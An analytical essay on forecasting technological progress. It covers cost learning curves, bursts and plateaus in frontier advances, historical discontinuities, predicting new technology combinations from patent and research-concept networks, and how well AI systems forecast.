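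Farmer and Lafond's trend looks more impressive when compared with what others projected at the time. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the teams projected that solar investment costs would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which left them at 20% of their starting level after a decade. The teams' average would have left them at 77%. Farmer and Lafond's trend of 10% a year would have left them at about 35%, which is also too high but much closer.

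These teams were exploring scenarios and did not call their results forecasts. Many also set minimum costs, and actual costs later fell below them. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review, describes a comparison of expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. Both the trend laws and the experts tended to predict slower cost declines than occurred. Experts can also be too optimistic. For decades, they forecast that nuclear power in the United States would cost about a third of what it actually did.

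Forecasts of how much solar power people would install have done worse. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error estimates for this extrapolation and warned that production departs from exponential growth more than costs do. Installed capacity was 579 gigawatts in 2019 and about 2,400 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). At that growth rate, about 27% a year, the same calculation gives 21 years to reach the 20% share instead of 14.

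The forecasts of Wright's law and Moore's law should begin to diverge when production grows more slowly, because only Wright's law predicts that costs will then fall more slowly. Solar electricity from new large plants cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024, according to IRENA (2025), and $44 in 2025. In the foreword to the report by Dardour and colleagues, IRENA's director-general, Francesco La Camera, writes that solar costs have "begun to stabilise". IRENA expects costs to keep falling to 2035, but more slowly.

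It is too early to call this a break in the trend. Capacity grew by about 27% in 2025, and the experience curve for panels implies that this should have cut their prices by about 9%. But panel prices typically differ from their trend by 15% in a single year, and electricity costs also depend on land, labour and interest rates. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecasts have held up partly because their error ranges are wide. Under their model, even five years without a fall in panel prices would be only about one standard deviation from the forecast.

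### Costs that never fell

Coal is the standard counterexample. Its cost has stayed roughly constant after inflation, and Way and colleagues think the same is true of the great majority of technologies. Capturing carbon dioxide from smokestacks and storing it underground, for example, is no cheaper than when it began commercially 50 years ago.

Costs that stay roughly constant can be forecast too. Way and colleagues use a separate model for coal, oil and gas, in which prices fluctuate but tend to return to a long-run average. Miners keep improving their methods, but they also use up the easiest deposits, and the two effects roughly cancel.

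*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes commodities, such as coal, from technologies, such as power stations. Power stations got cheaper for much of the twentieth century, until about 1980. But Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity. Even if everything else became free, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much, unless the stations burned less coal for each unit of electricity. In the component model, coal would be the part that never improves and eventually makes up most of the cost.

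This would give a forecaster some warning if every cost that fails to fall were a raw material. Nuclear power is a harder case because it looked like a young, rapidly growing technology in the 1970s, much as solar did later, but then became more expensive.

### The missing failures

Products that fail rarely leave long cost records. Nagy and colleagues required at least 10 consecutive years of data on both cost and production, which excluded products that manufacturers abandoned sooner. Many of the chemicals in these datasets come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which promoted experience curves to managers. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* warns of a strong sample bias and says the old rule that costs fall by 20% per doubling is almost certainly a result of such bias.

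Farmer and Lafond also dropped the 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement. They tested each technology on its complete record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. If a product's cost fell for 10 years and then climbed back, a forecaster in year 10 would have extrapolated the fall and been badly wrong. But the product might fail the test on its full record, and the results would then leave out those bad forecasts. The risk that costs will turn out higher than forecast is therefore probably somewhat greater than their error formula implies.

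The pattern of errors held when they removed half the technologies at random. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a small group of products, but it can't correct for products that were never in the sample.

The abandoned products are mostly irrelevant when we forecast a technology that already has 20 years of falling costs, such as batteries, because few abandoned products ever had such a record. They matter much more for a technology that has just appeared, because we can't use the datasets to estimate what share of new technologies ever start getting cheaper.

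### Does production cause the fall?

Sahal's calculation shows that an experience curve can appear without any learning. Falling costs can also cause production to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Some measured curves are hard to attribute to experience. The cost of isopropyl alcohol fell by about 4% a year while its production grew by about 2%. Fitting Wright's law to these figures implies that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 69%. For Danish wind turbines, whose production grew quickly, the same method gives 5%. It seems unlikely that chemical companies learn so much more from each doubling than turbine makers do. A simpler explanation is that other things were making the alcohol cheaper.

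Research, larger factories and cheaper materials all lower costs. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a paper on machines that make hydrogen from water, objects that experience curves attribute all of these savings to production. Some technologies have also improved a great deal before anyone produced them in quantity.

Way and colleagues accept that experience does not directly cause costs to fall. They use it because it is easy to measure and tends to rise with research and effort, which do lower costs. They also reached similar conclusions when they repeated their analysis with Moore's law, which is reassuring if production keeps growing as it has. It is less reassuring for a government deciding whether to pay for a sudden expansion, because the two laws then make different predictions and past data contain few such cases. For example, if a subsidy doubles the growth rate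 of cumulative production from 0.30 to 0.60, Wright's law with $\alpha$ at one-third predicts that costs will fall by about 20% a year instead of 10%, while Moore's law predicts no change in the rate of decline.

### Before the first unit

Forecasters can fit an experience curve only to a technology that already exists. In 1950 nobody could have extrapolated the price of solar panels for satellites, because neither the panels nor the satellites existed yet. Since the curves describe what happens to an invention after it is made, they do not refute the arguments of Kauffman and Popper.

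People use experience curves even for technologies that don't exist yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) includes Wright's law in its cost estimates for fusion power stations and treats the learning rate as one of several uncertain inputs. No commercial fusion plant has run, so nobody can measure that rate. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) cites a survey of experts who thought that costs might fall by 8% to 20% with each doubling. For existing fission plants, historical estimates range from 2% to 15%, and some studies found that costs rose.

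Going from the first fusion plant to the hundredth takes between six and seven doublings of the number built. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling, the hundredth plant will cost 23% as much as the first, and if they fall by 8%, it will cost 57% as much. If fusion follows the worst experience of nuclear power, the hundredth plant will cost more than the first. All of these estimates are relative to the cost of the first plant, which nobody has built yet.

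## Sudden advances and long plateaus

The price of solar panels reflects many separate changes to materials, machines and factories, and it has fallen fairly steadily from year to year. The best result on a single task usually improves less smoothly, and can stay the same for years before improving several times in quick succession. If a steady trend is made up of uneven steps like these, a forecaster needs to know when they will average out.

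A *frontier advance* is a new best result on a measured task or product attribute. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) traced these advances through 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. Their nine datasets cover superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, biomedical contests, two data-science contest sites, programming contests, Formula 1 racing, and experiments in which people took turns improving a wheel. For each task, they marked every attempt that beat all earlier ones.

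In all nine, most advances come in short bursts, and most attempts fall within a few long stretches without an advance. The probability of waiting $w$ attempts for the next advance falls roughly as a power of $w$, with an exponent between 2 and 3. If the exponent is 2, a wait ten times as long is only a hundred times rarer. If every attempt had the same chance of success, very long waits would almost never happen.

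The actual number of advances grows faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts $n$, but slower than $n$ itself. If attempts were independent draws, like the recipes in Jones's model, the count would grow logarithmically, reaching about 7.5 advances after 1,000 attempts and 9.8 after 10,000. If people always had the same chance of improving on the current best, the count would grow in proportion to $n$.

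The advances are also linked in time. The longer a task has gone without one, the longer it will probably wait for the next.

Yin and Wang found these patterns in each set of data separately, so the patterns don't come only from the 5.8 million entries from the contest site Kaggle. But the AI data contain only 10,439 results for 385 tasks, or about 27 per task, which is a short history for testing claims about the long run.

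### Resets and refinements

To explain the patterns, Yin and Wang treat a solution as a set of many components, each with its own score. Every new attempt is one of two kinds:

- In a *radical reset*, which happens with probability $p$, the inventor starts again and draws new random scores for all the components.
- In an *incremental refinement*, the inventor keeps the best solution so far and redraws one component. Once a new version of that component beats the old one, work moves on to the next component.

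The refinements are much like the component changes in McNerney and colleagues' model of falling costs. Each success opens up a component that nobody has worked on for long, so another success is likely to follow soon. When a component is already very good, people can try new versions for a long time without improving it.

We can work out how long a dry spell should last. Suppose people have tried $q$ versions of a component and are about to try $w$ more. The best of all $q+w$ versions is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is one of the old ones is $q/(q+w)$. The same reasoning applies to resets. If there have been $n$ attempts in all, and $Q$ since the last advance, then

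$$P(\text{no advance in the next } w \text{ attempts}) \approx \frac{n}{n+w}\times\frac{Q}{Q+w}.$$

The probability $p$ cancels out because it affects past and future attempts equally. After 1,000 attempts, if the last advance came 10 attempts ago, there is about a 50% chance of another in the next 10. If it came 100 attempts ago, the chance is about 10%.

In the model, the expected number of advances after $n$ attempts grows like $n/\ln n$ for any mix of resets and refinements that includes some refinements. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of advances by about 7.5.

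### Why the long run is hard to predict

If advances were independent of one another, chance variation would mostly average out. The variance of the number of advances would be no larger than the mean, so a forecast of 100 advances would have a standard deviation of at most 10, or 10%, and a forecast of 10,000 would have one of at most 100, or 1%.

In Yin and Wang's data, the variance grows roughly like the square of the mean, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. If forecasts of 100 advances are typically off by 30%, forecasts of 10,000 will also be off by about 30%. A task with a lucky start tends to have more advances soon afterwards, and its lead over other tasks persists. In the model, the variance is the square of the mean divided by $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of attempts, so the percentage error shrinks, but very slowly. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000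 reduces it by only about 29%.

Differences in difficulty between tasks may explain part of this. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with an advance on one attempt in 10, and half are hard, with an advance on one in 100. A task that has gone a long time without an advance is then probably a hard one, so its next advance will probably take a long time too. The variance across tasks also grows like the square of the mean, even though no burst causes another. Yin and Wang's model produces the same pattern with identical tasks, so differences in difficulty aren't necessary, but real tasks surely differ. Which explanation is right matters because a forecaster can learn how hard a task is from its past, while early luck is much less useful for predicting the distant future.

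Yin and Wang also tested the model's prediction that advances should come faster when contestants share their work, since people can refine the best solution only if they can see it. The early contests in a programming series were fully open, while later ones kept solutions secret for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many advances as secret phases of the same length. In closed data-science contests, whoever held the lead kept making advances at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

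Yin and Wang expect something similar in AI, where some companies publish their models and others keep them private. If they are right, a forecast based on past attempts would need to allow for changes in secrecy. But 2.3 times as many advances does not necessarily mean 2.3 times as much progress, because tiny and large improvements count equally, and open contests make tiny ones easy.

### Advances in electronic components

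In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) measured the size of advances as well as their number, using 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They define a capability as a number on a specification sheet, such as the clock speed of a memory chip. For each year, they found the level that only the top 1% of products reached. The frontier is the highest such level to date, and an advance counts as substantial if it raises the frontier by at least 26%.

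Twenty-nine capabilities were selected for close study, and substantial advances in consecutive years were grouped into episodes. Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) consisted of a single observed year. In 73 three-year windows that began with a substantial advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. With steady growth, that share would have been one third.

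Rare events scattered at random would produce figures much like these. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's larger sample of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in about 11% of the years. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year. If all gains were also the same size, the first would supply about 89% of the three-year improvement. The real figures are lower, so if the 29 capabilities had a similar rate, their advances were slightly more clustered than chance would predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that a best-so-far measure produces steps by construction, and that showing anything beyond that would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

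They also used two models to try to forecast which of the 204 capabilities would have a substantial advance in a given year, and tested both with hindcasts. The first model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as the time since its last advance. The second added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, including the number of products, the turnover of leading manufacturers and recent advances in related capabilities.

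They scored the models by *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case with an advance a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding the market indicators lowered the AUC in 15 of the 19 test years, and by an average of 0.042 across all 19. The forecasts also became overconfident. When the larger model gave chances between 30% and 40%, advances followed only 10% of the time, though there were just 40 such forecasts.

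More information made the forecasts worse, probably because it added too many variables, as in Nagy and colleagues' combination of Wright's and Moore's laws. Some of the early forecasts were based on only 55 past cases. The catalogues lack prices and sales, so the result doesn't show that markets are irrelevant to invention.

The simpler model also predicted poorly. Its average squared error (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) was 0.0980. Giving every capability an 11% chance every year would have scored slightly better, at 0.0975. Nobody could have known in advance that 11% was the right number, but the comparison suggests that a frontier's history is of little use in predicting the year of its next big step.

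### Jumps measured in years of progress

Both studies treat an advance as an ordinary event, but a planner may worry more about the rare advance that goes far beyond the trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for such advances in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The investigation measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose the last result was 600 units, progress had been 2 units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a 95-year jump.

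The group looked at 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, from 63 events. Many of these trends were noisy or had few data points, so a jump of that size was not very surprising. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century of progress that also stood clearly outside the earlier trend. Five of them are below.

| Event | What it improved | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
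| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 years |

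About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one of these large, clear jumps. That is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It counts 12 (24%) with a "big" discontinuity, and guesses that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These are one person's judgements, mostly from reading Wikipedia, so they give only a rough idea of how common jumps are.

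The size of a jump also depends on the trend we expected. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years early if ships were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve heading for infinity in the late 1860s. By that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (It took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship, so the curve was a poor guide too.)

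Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in fast-moving fields. A sudden tenfold improvement equals about 230 years of progress in a technology that improves by 1% a year, but only about 7 years in one that improves by 40%. This may partly explain why AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in computer chess, or from the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. For the contest, the group also had only two earlier years for comparison. A tenfold improvement may still be hard to plan for even if it arrives only seven years early.

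### Would anyone have seen them coming?

Finding a jump in the historical record is different from testing whether people could have forecast it. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses the example of the second transatlantic telegraph cable. By AI Impacts' method, it was a jump of 1,335 years, because the first cable had been extremely slow and failed after about a month. But people at the time knew how well a normal cable worked on land. They would have asked when somebody would pay for another attempt, which they could not have learned from a trend line through past message speeds.

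Some of the largest jumps come from a technology that had been improving steadily but couldn't yet do the task being measured. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Planes got faster every year, but this had no effect on the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one could cover the distance. The record then roughly quadrupled. A forecaster could have expected a jump from the speed and range of planes, but not from the record alone. Grace makes a similar argument about missiles.

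Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee because they depended on fission, which physicists had only recently discovered. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold over a thousand years, and that record gave no reason to expect a weapon thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

A jump can also be a sign of faster progress to come. In 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Superconductors are a good example. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor made of an unexpected material, a ceramic. It was only modestly ahead of the temperature trend, but a related ceramic broke the record by far more the next year. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7. In Yin and Wang's terms, this looks like a radical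 reset followed by a burst of refinements.

### How jumps can add up to a steady trend

Yin and Wang count advances per attempt on single tasks, while cost trends measure the total size of the gains per year, usually in a product with many parts, so both can be right. The number of attempts per year can also change. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led a combined index of AI benchmarks for about a year, until early 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, but each jump was smaller.

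Even in the trends that AI Impacts chose because they were likely to contain jumps, only about 14% of all progress came from large, clear ones. Most of the remaining progress can average out. For example, suppose the score on a task has a 10% chance each year of rising 10 points and otherwise stays the same. It rises 1 point a year on average, but the standard deviation of the yearly gain is 3 points, and there is a 35% chance that the score won't move for a decade.

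If 100 such tasks jump independently, their average score still gains 1 point a year, but the standard deviation falls to 0.3. The average therefore rises steadily even though none of the individual scores do. If a single breakthrough moves all 100 tasks at once, the average behaves exactly like the score on one task.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that each year, each task has an 8% chance of its own 10-point jump, and there is a 2% chance of a shared breakthrough that adds 10 points to every task.

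| What we measure | Average yearly gain | Standard deviation | Chance of no gain in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 1 | 3 | 35% |
| Average of 100, separate jumps | 1 | 0.3 | practically none |
| Average of 100, all jump together | 1 | 3 | 35% |
| Average of 100, with a rare shared breakthrough | 1 | 1.4 | practically none |

The last row is the dangerous one for a forecaster, because there is an 82% chance that ten years of data will contain no shared breakthrough. In that case, the average will have risen by about 0.8 points a year, and the standard deviation of the yearly gains will be only 0.27, about a fifth of its true value. When the breakthrough comes, the average gains about 10.8 points in one year, which is a jump of more than 12 years by AI Impacts' measure. A forecaster using Farmer and Lafond's error formula would have no warning of this, since the formula estimates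 future shocks from past ones.

More tasks don't solve the problem. If the yearly gains of any two tasks have correlation $\rho$, and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average of $N$ tasks is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

This variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however large $N$ gets. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million tasks is no steadier than the average of 10 independent ones.

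Averaging also doesn't help with a quantity that is a maximum. The transatlantic speed record belongs to whichever vehicle is fastest, so planes alone could raise it. The cost of a solar panel, by contrast, is a sum, so making one part much cheaper can cut the total by at most that part's share.

### Do AI abilities jump together?

AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 language models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

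We can't put 0.73 into the formula, because the formula needs the correlation between yearly gains and these studies correlate scores. If every ability improved smoothly and separately, newer models would still beat older ones on every test, so the scores would be highly correlated without any shared jumps. Krakauer (2026) notes this problem in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, along with the overlap in companies' training text.

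Reasoning models are better evidence of a shared jump, in which one change in method raises scores on several benchmarks at about the same time. Companies train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and the first ones appeared in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that on three tests of science and mathematics, the method improved results as much as a roughly tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training would have. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also links reasoning models to faster progress on three of four broader measures.

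Reasoning models didn't raise all benchmark scores equally. Krakauer looked at four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, one factor explained 92% of the variation in scores. Among four models from late 2024 onwards, it explained 64%, apparently because reasoning models had pulled ahead mainly on the hardest problems. Four models are far too few to be conclusive, but a breakthrough of this kind would raise average scores on mathematics tests much more than average performance across everything people use AI for.

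## Predicting which technologies will be combined next

A forecaster can often predict a technology's cost without knowing what engineers will invent to reach it. Predicting the inventions themselves is harder, but the theory of recombination suggests a way to try. A forecaster can represent technologies as a network in which each technology is a *node* and a *link* joins any two that somebody has already combined. The next new combination is a link that is missing today. *Link prediction* means ranking the missing links by how likely they are to appear, and computer scientists already had methods for doing this in other networks.

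With 7,200 technologies there are about 26 million possible pairs, and an invention can appear in the ranking before anyone has thought of it.

### Patent codes as words

Every patent carries codes from the International Patent Classification, which sorts technology into ever narrower groups. Fenoaltea and colleagues used 7,200 of these groups as nodes and took their links from 1.3 million European patents. They suspected that inventors begin to describe two technologies in similar language years before anyone puts both in one patent. They measured this in four steps:

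1. They took BERT, a small language model, and added each patent code to its vocabulary as if it were a word.
2. They trained it on the titles, abstracts and codes of patents, hiding some of the words and codes so that the model had to guess them from the rest.
3. For each code on each patent, the trained model produces a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Codes used in similar contexts get similar lists.
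4. To compare two codes, they compared all the lists for one with all the lists for the other, and averaged the closest 1% of matches. They call the result *context similarity*.

They used only the closest matches because one code can cover very different uses. Lasers, for example, are used in both surgery and printing, and only one of those uses has to be relevant to a new combination.

Common codes sometimes land on the same patent by accident, so Fenoaltea and colleagues did not count every first meeting as an innovation. For each pair they calculated

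$$z = \frac{O - E}{\sigma},$$

where $O$ is the number of patents with both codes, $E$ is the number expected from how common each code is, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that expectation. They counted only the pairs with the highest $z$, usually one pair in 20,000.

The strictest test used similarity measured in patents from 2019 to 2023 to predict new pairs in 2024. The method ranked a pair that went on to combine above one that did not 93.6% of the time (an AUC of 0.936). An existing model trained on patents, without the codes in its vocabulary, scored 0.725. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with about 25 times as many parameters scored 0.856. With half as many pairs counted as innovations, the new method scored 0.940 and the existing patent model fell to 0.682.

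The signal also appears early. In 2006, the first year examined, pairs of technologies that would first be combined in 2023 were already more similar, on average, than random pairs, and their similarity rose steadily after that. Fenoaltea and colleagues describe this as a signal almost 20 years ahead. But it is an average over many pairs, and some of those technologies were probably closely related all along. In another test, similarity measured from 2006 to 2010 ranked the new pairs of much later years about as well as those of 2011 to 2015. The method therefore seems better at identifying which technologies are likely to be combined than at predicting when.

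### One pair in 20,000

Even with an AUC of 0.936, most of the pairs a test flags would not combine, because new combinations are so rare. Suppose 1,000 of 20 million pairs will combine, and a test flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 800 pairs that will combine and about a million that won't, so only about 0.08% of the flagged pairs would be correct.

If $b$ is the share of pairs that combine (the *base rate*), $s$ the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged pair combines is

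$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}.$$

For half the flags to be right, with $s$ still at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.004%.

A forecaster can do better by looking only at the top of the ranking. The improvement depends on the scores at the extremes, which the AUC hardly measures. For example, if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.936 would put their centres about 2.15 standard deviations apart and give the following results.

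| Pairs taken from the top | Pairs that combine | Share that combine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 40 | 4% |
| 10,000 | about 130 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | about 340 | 0.34% |
| 1,000,000 | about 690 | 0.07% |

Of the top 1,000 predicted pairs, 96% are wrong, so the list shouldn't be used to announce the next invention. But finding one pair that combines would take about 25 checks from the list, compared with about 20,000 with random picks. That makes the list very useful to a company or research funder that can investigate each candidate cheaply, but of little help to a government that would have to write a regulation for every pair.

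### Links between research concepts

Predictions are right more often when new links are common. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) uses a network of 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers. Two concepts are linked if they appear in the same title or abstract. Ten methods, several from a public competition, ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked one, three or five years later.

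Only about 1% to 3% of the pairs became linked, but that is at least 200 times the rate in the patent test. At a base rate of 2%, if a test catches 80% of the pairs that become linked and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about a quarter of the pairs it flags will become linked. The best methods reached an AUC of about 0.93, and more than 0.995 for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers. Methods that used features chosen by people, such as how many links each concept already had, did better than methods that learned their own features.

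The second figure is surprising, and Krenn and colleagues wanted to explain it. Popularity is probably part of the explanation. "Neural network" had more links than any other concept, so a forecaster could do quite well by predicting that popular concepts will keep forming new links. Such a forecast requires little insight into AI, and the $z$ score in the patent study is meant to guard against this effect of popularity.

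The test also uses some hindsight. Krenn and colleagues took their list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so a forecast based on the 2016 network could include concepts that nobody had yet written about, and whose names a real forecaster in 2016 would not have had.

Later projects have tried to make more useful predictions. Two concepts can appear in the same abstract because one improves the other, or because someone has shown that they don't work together. *SCoR* (2026) therefore splits the forecast into three stages: whether two concepts will appear in the same paper, whether the paper will support a real relation between them, and what kind of relation it will be. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) tries to predict which new pairs will have a high impact, and reports an AUC of 0.948 using 141 features of the network.

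The highest-ranked predictions in a real ranking can be very accurate. In *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (2026), 72 of the 100 highest-ranked concept pairs formed within two years, against a base rate of 1.75%. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs with no earlier link, 39% formed within two years of December 2015, and 57% within two years of December 2019. An engineer could reasonably use such a list to decide what to read. However, these forecasts cover only which concepts will appear together in a paper, which is a much smaller step than building a working machine.

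Krenn and colleagues hope this work will lead to software that suggests research ideas. That goal partly conflicts with accuracy, because the safest predictions are combinations that researchers were about to try anyway, which makes them the least useful to suggest.

### What a ranking of pairs leaves out

The transformer shows how these methods can miss an important invention. The patent classification puts nearly all kinds of neural network in one group, so using attention and residual connections in the same network would not count as a new combination. A network of research concepts is finer, but attention and machine translation had been linked since 2014, so that link would not have been new either. A method that predicts new links also cannot represent the decision to leave out recurrence.

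Many inventions also combine more than two technologies. The 7,200 patent groups form about 62 billion possible triples, compared with 26 million pairs. Fenoaltea and colleagues suggest extending their method to triples, but if a smaller share of triples than of pairs is useful, false alarms will be even harder to manage.

Categories that don't exist yet are a more basic problem. Fenoaltea and colleagues tested their method on years when the classification stayed consistent, which makes the test fair but excludes any technology that would have needed a new code. The claim that some possibilities cannot be listed in advance still applies here, because a list of pairs covers only the categories that someone has already named. In *Bridging Concepts*, Shin and Whang (2026) test their system on concepts absent from its training data. This is a useful test of whether a method can handle a new concept,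 but someone has to have named the concept first.

A link also doesn't show how much a combination will matter. The $z$ score measures whether two codes appear together unusually often, which can happen when a minor improvement produces many patents. Citations are a better sign of importance but can take years to accumulate. *PreScience* (2026), a set of forecasting tests built from scientific papers, includes predicting how many citations a paper will get in its first 12 months. A similar 12-month measure would probably have missed the importance of the triode, which took several years to prove useful.

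### Asking an AI system

Instead of ranking pairs, one can ask an AI system what will happen. On ordinary questions about the near future, this now works about as well as asking skilled people. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the AI team did worse. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer, well within what chance could produce, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

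The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison uses human forecasts collected in 2024. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems in the same season.

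Scientific advances have been much harder for AI to forecast. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight fields. They turned these into 17,429 questions of four kinds and used them to test six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results below are for advances made public after each model's training data ended.

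| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | At best 53% right; always answering "no" gets 57% |
| Which of four methods will achieve it? | 43% to 79% right; guessing gets 25% |
| Propose a method that would achieve it | Best average score 5.0 out of 10 |
| When will it become public? | Median forecast 4 to 26 months too late |

One question was about drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. GPT-5.4 predicted that a certain finding would not appear by December 2025, chose the wrong method, and put the date at November 2029. The finding appeared in December 2025.

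The models were better at inventing sensible methods than at guessing which one scientists would use. When they proposed their own methods, graders scored these 4.8 to 6.0 out of 10 for feasibility, but at most 3.3 for resemblance to the method that had worked. The same difficulty arises with patents. Picking the right answer from four options is much easier than picking it from everything that might work.

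More information helped, but not enough. Wu and colleagues first let the models search the web only for material from before the cutoff, then let them search without restriction. The older material raised GPT-5.4's score on date forecasts by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrestricted search added another 0.44, presumably because the model could then often look up the answer.

Some of the poor results come from how the questions were made. Very few detailed scientific claims come true within a year or two, so a sensible forecaster would give nearly all of them a low probability. But Wu and colleagues started from advances that had happened, and the right answer was "yes" for 43% of the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 gave the low base rate as its reason for doubting the morphine finding, which is sound reasoning in the real world but lowers scores on this test. The date questions have the same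 problem. Every advance in the collection had occurred by March 2026, so any later guess counted as too late, and the collection had no advances that took longer than expected, which would have offset these errors.

Even so, a good forecaster should at least rate true claims as more likely than altered versions of them, and GPT-5.4 rejected the real morphine finding while accepting a false variant. Human participants also outperformed GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about 100 AI advances, getting 73% right against its 52.5% with the same background material. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was one of the weaker models in the study. The participants also answered after many of the events had happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the answer.

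The two sets of results are not directly comparable. The best tournament entries are specialised systems that search the news and combine several forecasts, while Wu and colleagues mostly tested models on their own. Stronger models have also come out since those tests, so AI may be able to forecast better than their results suggest.

There is still good reason to expect ordinary questions to be easier to forecast than new inventions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks that AI's main advantage is how quickly it can research past cases and base rates. For a question about Tesla's car deliveries, it can research many earlier quarters. Metaculus instructs its AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo. That is usually good advice for elections and car deliveries, but a new invention changes the status quo, and its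 closest precedents may be hard to identify.

Forecasts of AI have had the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that September.

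## Trends in AI capability and the forecasts built on them

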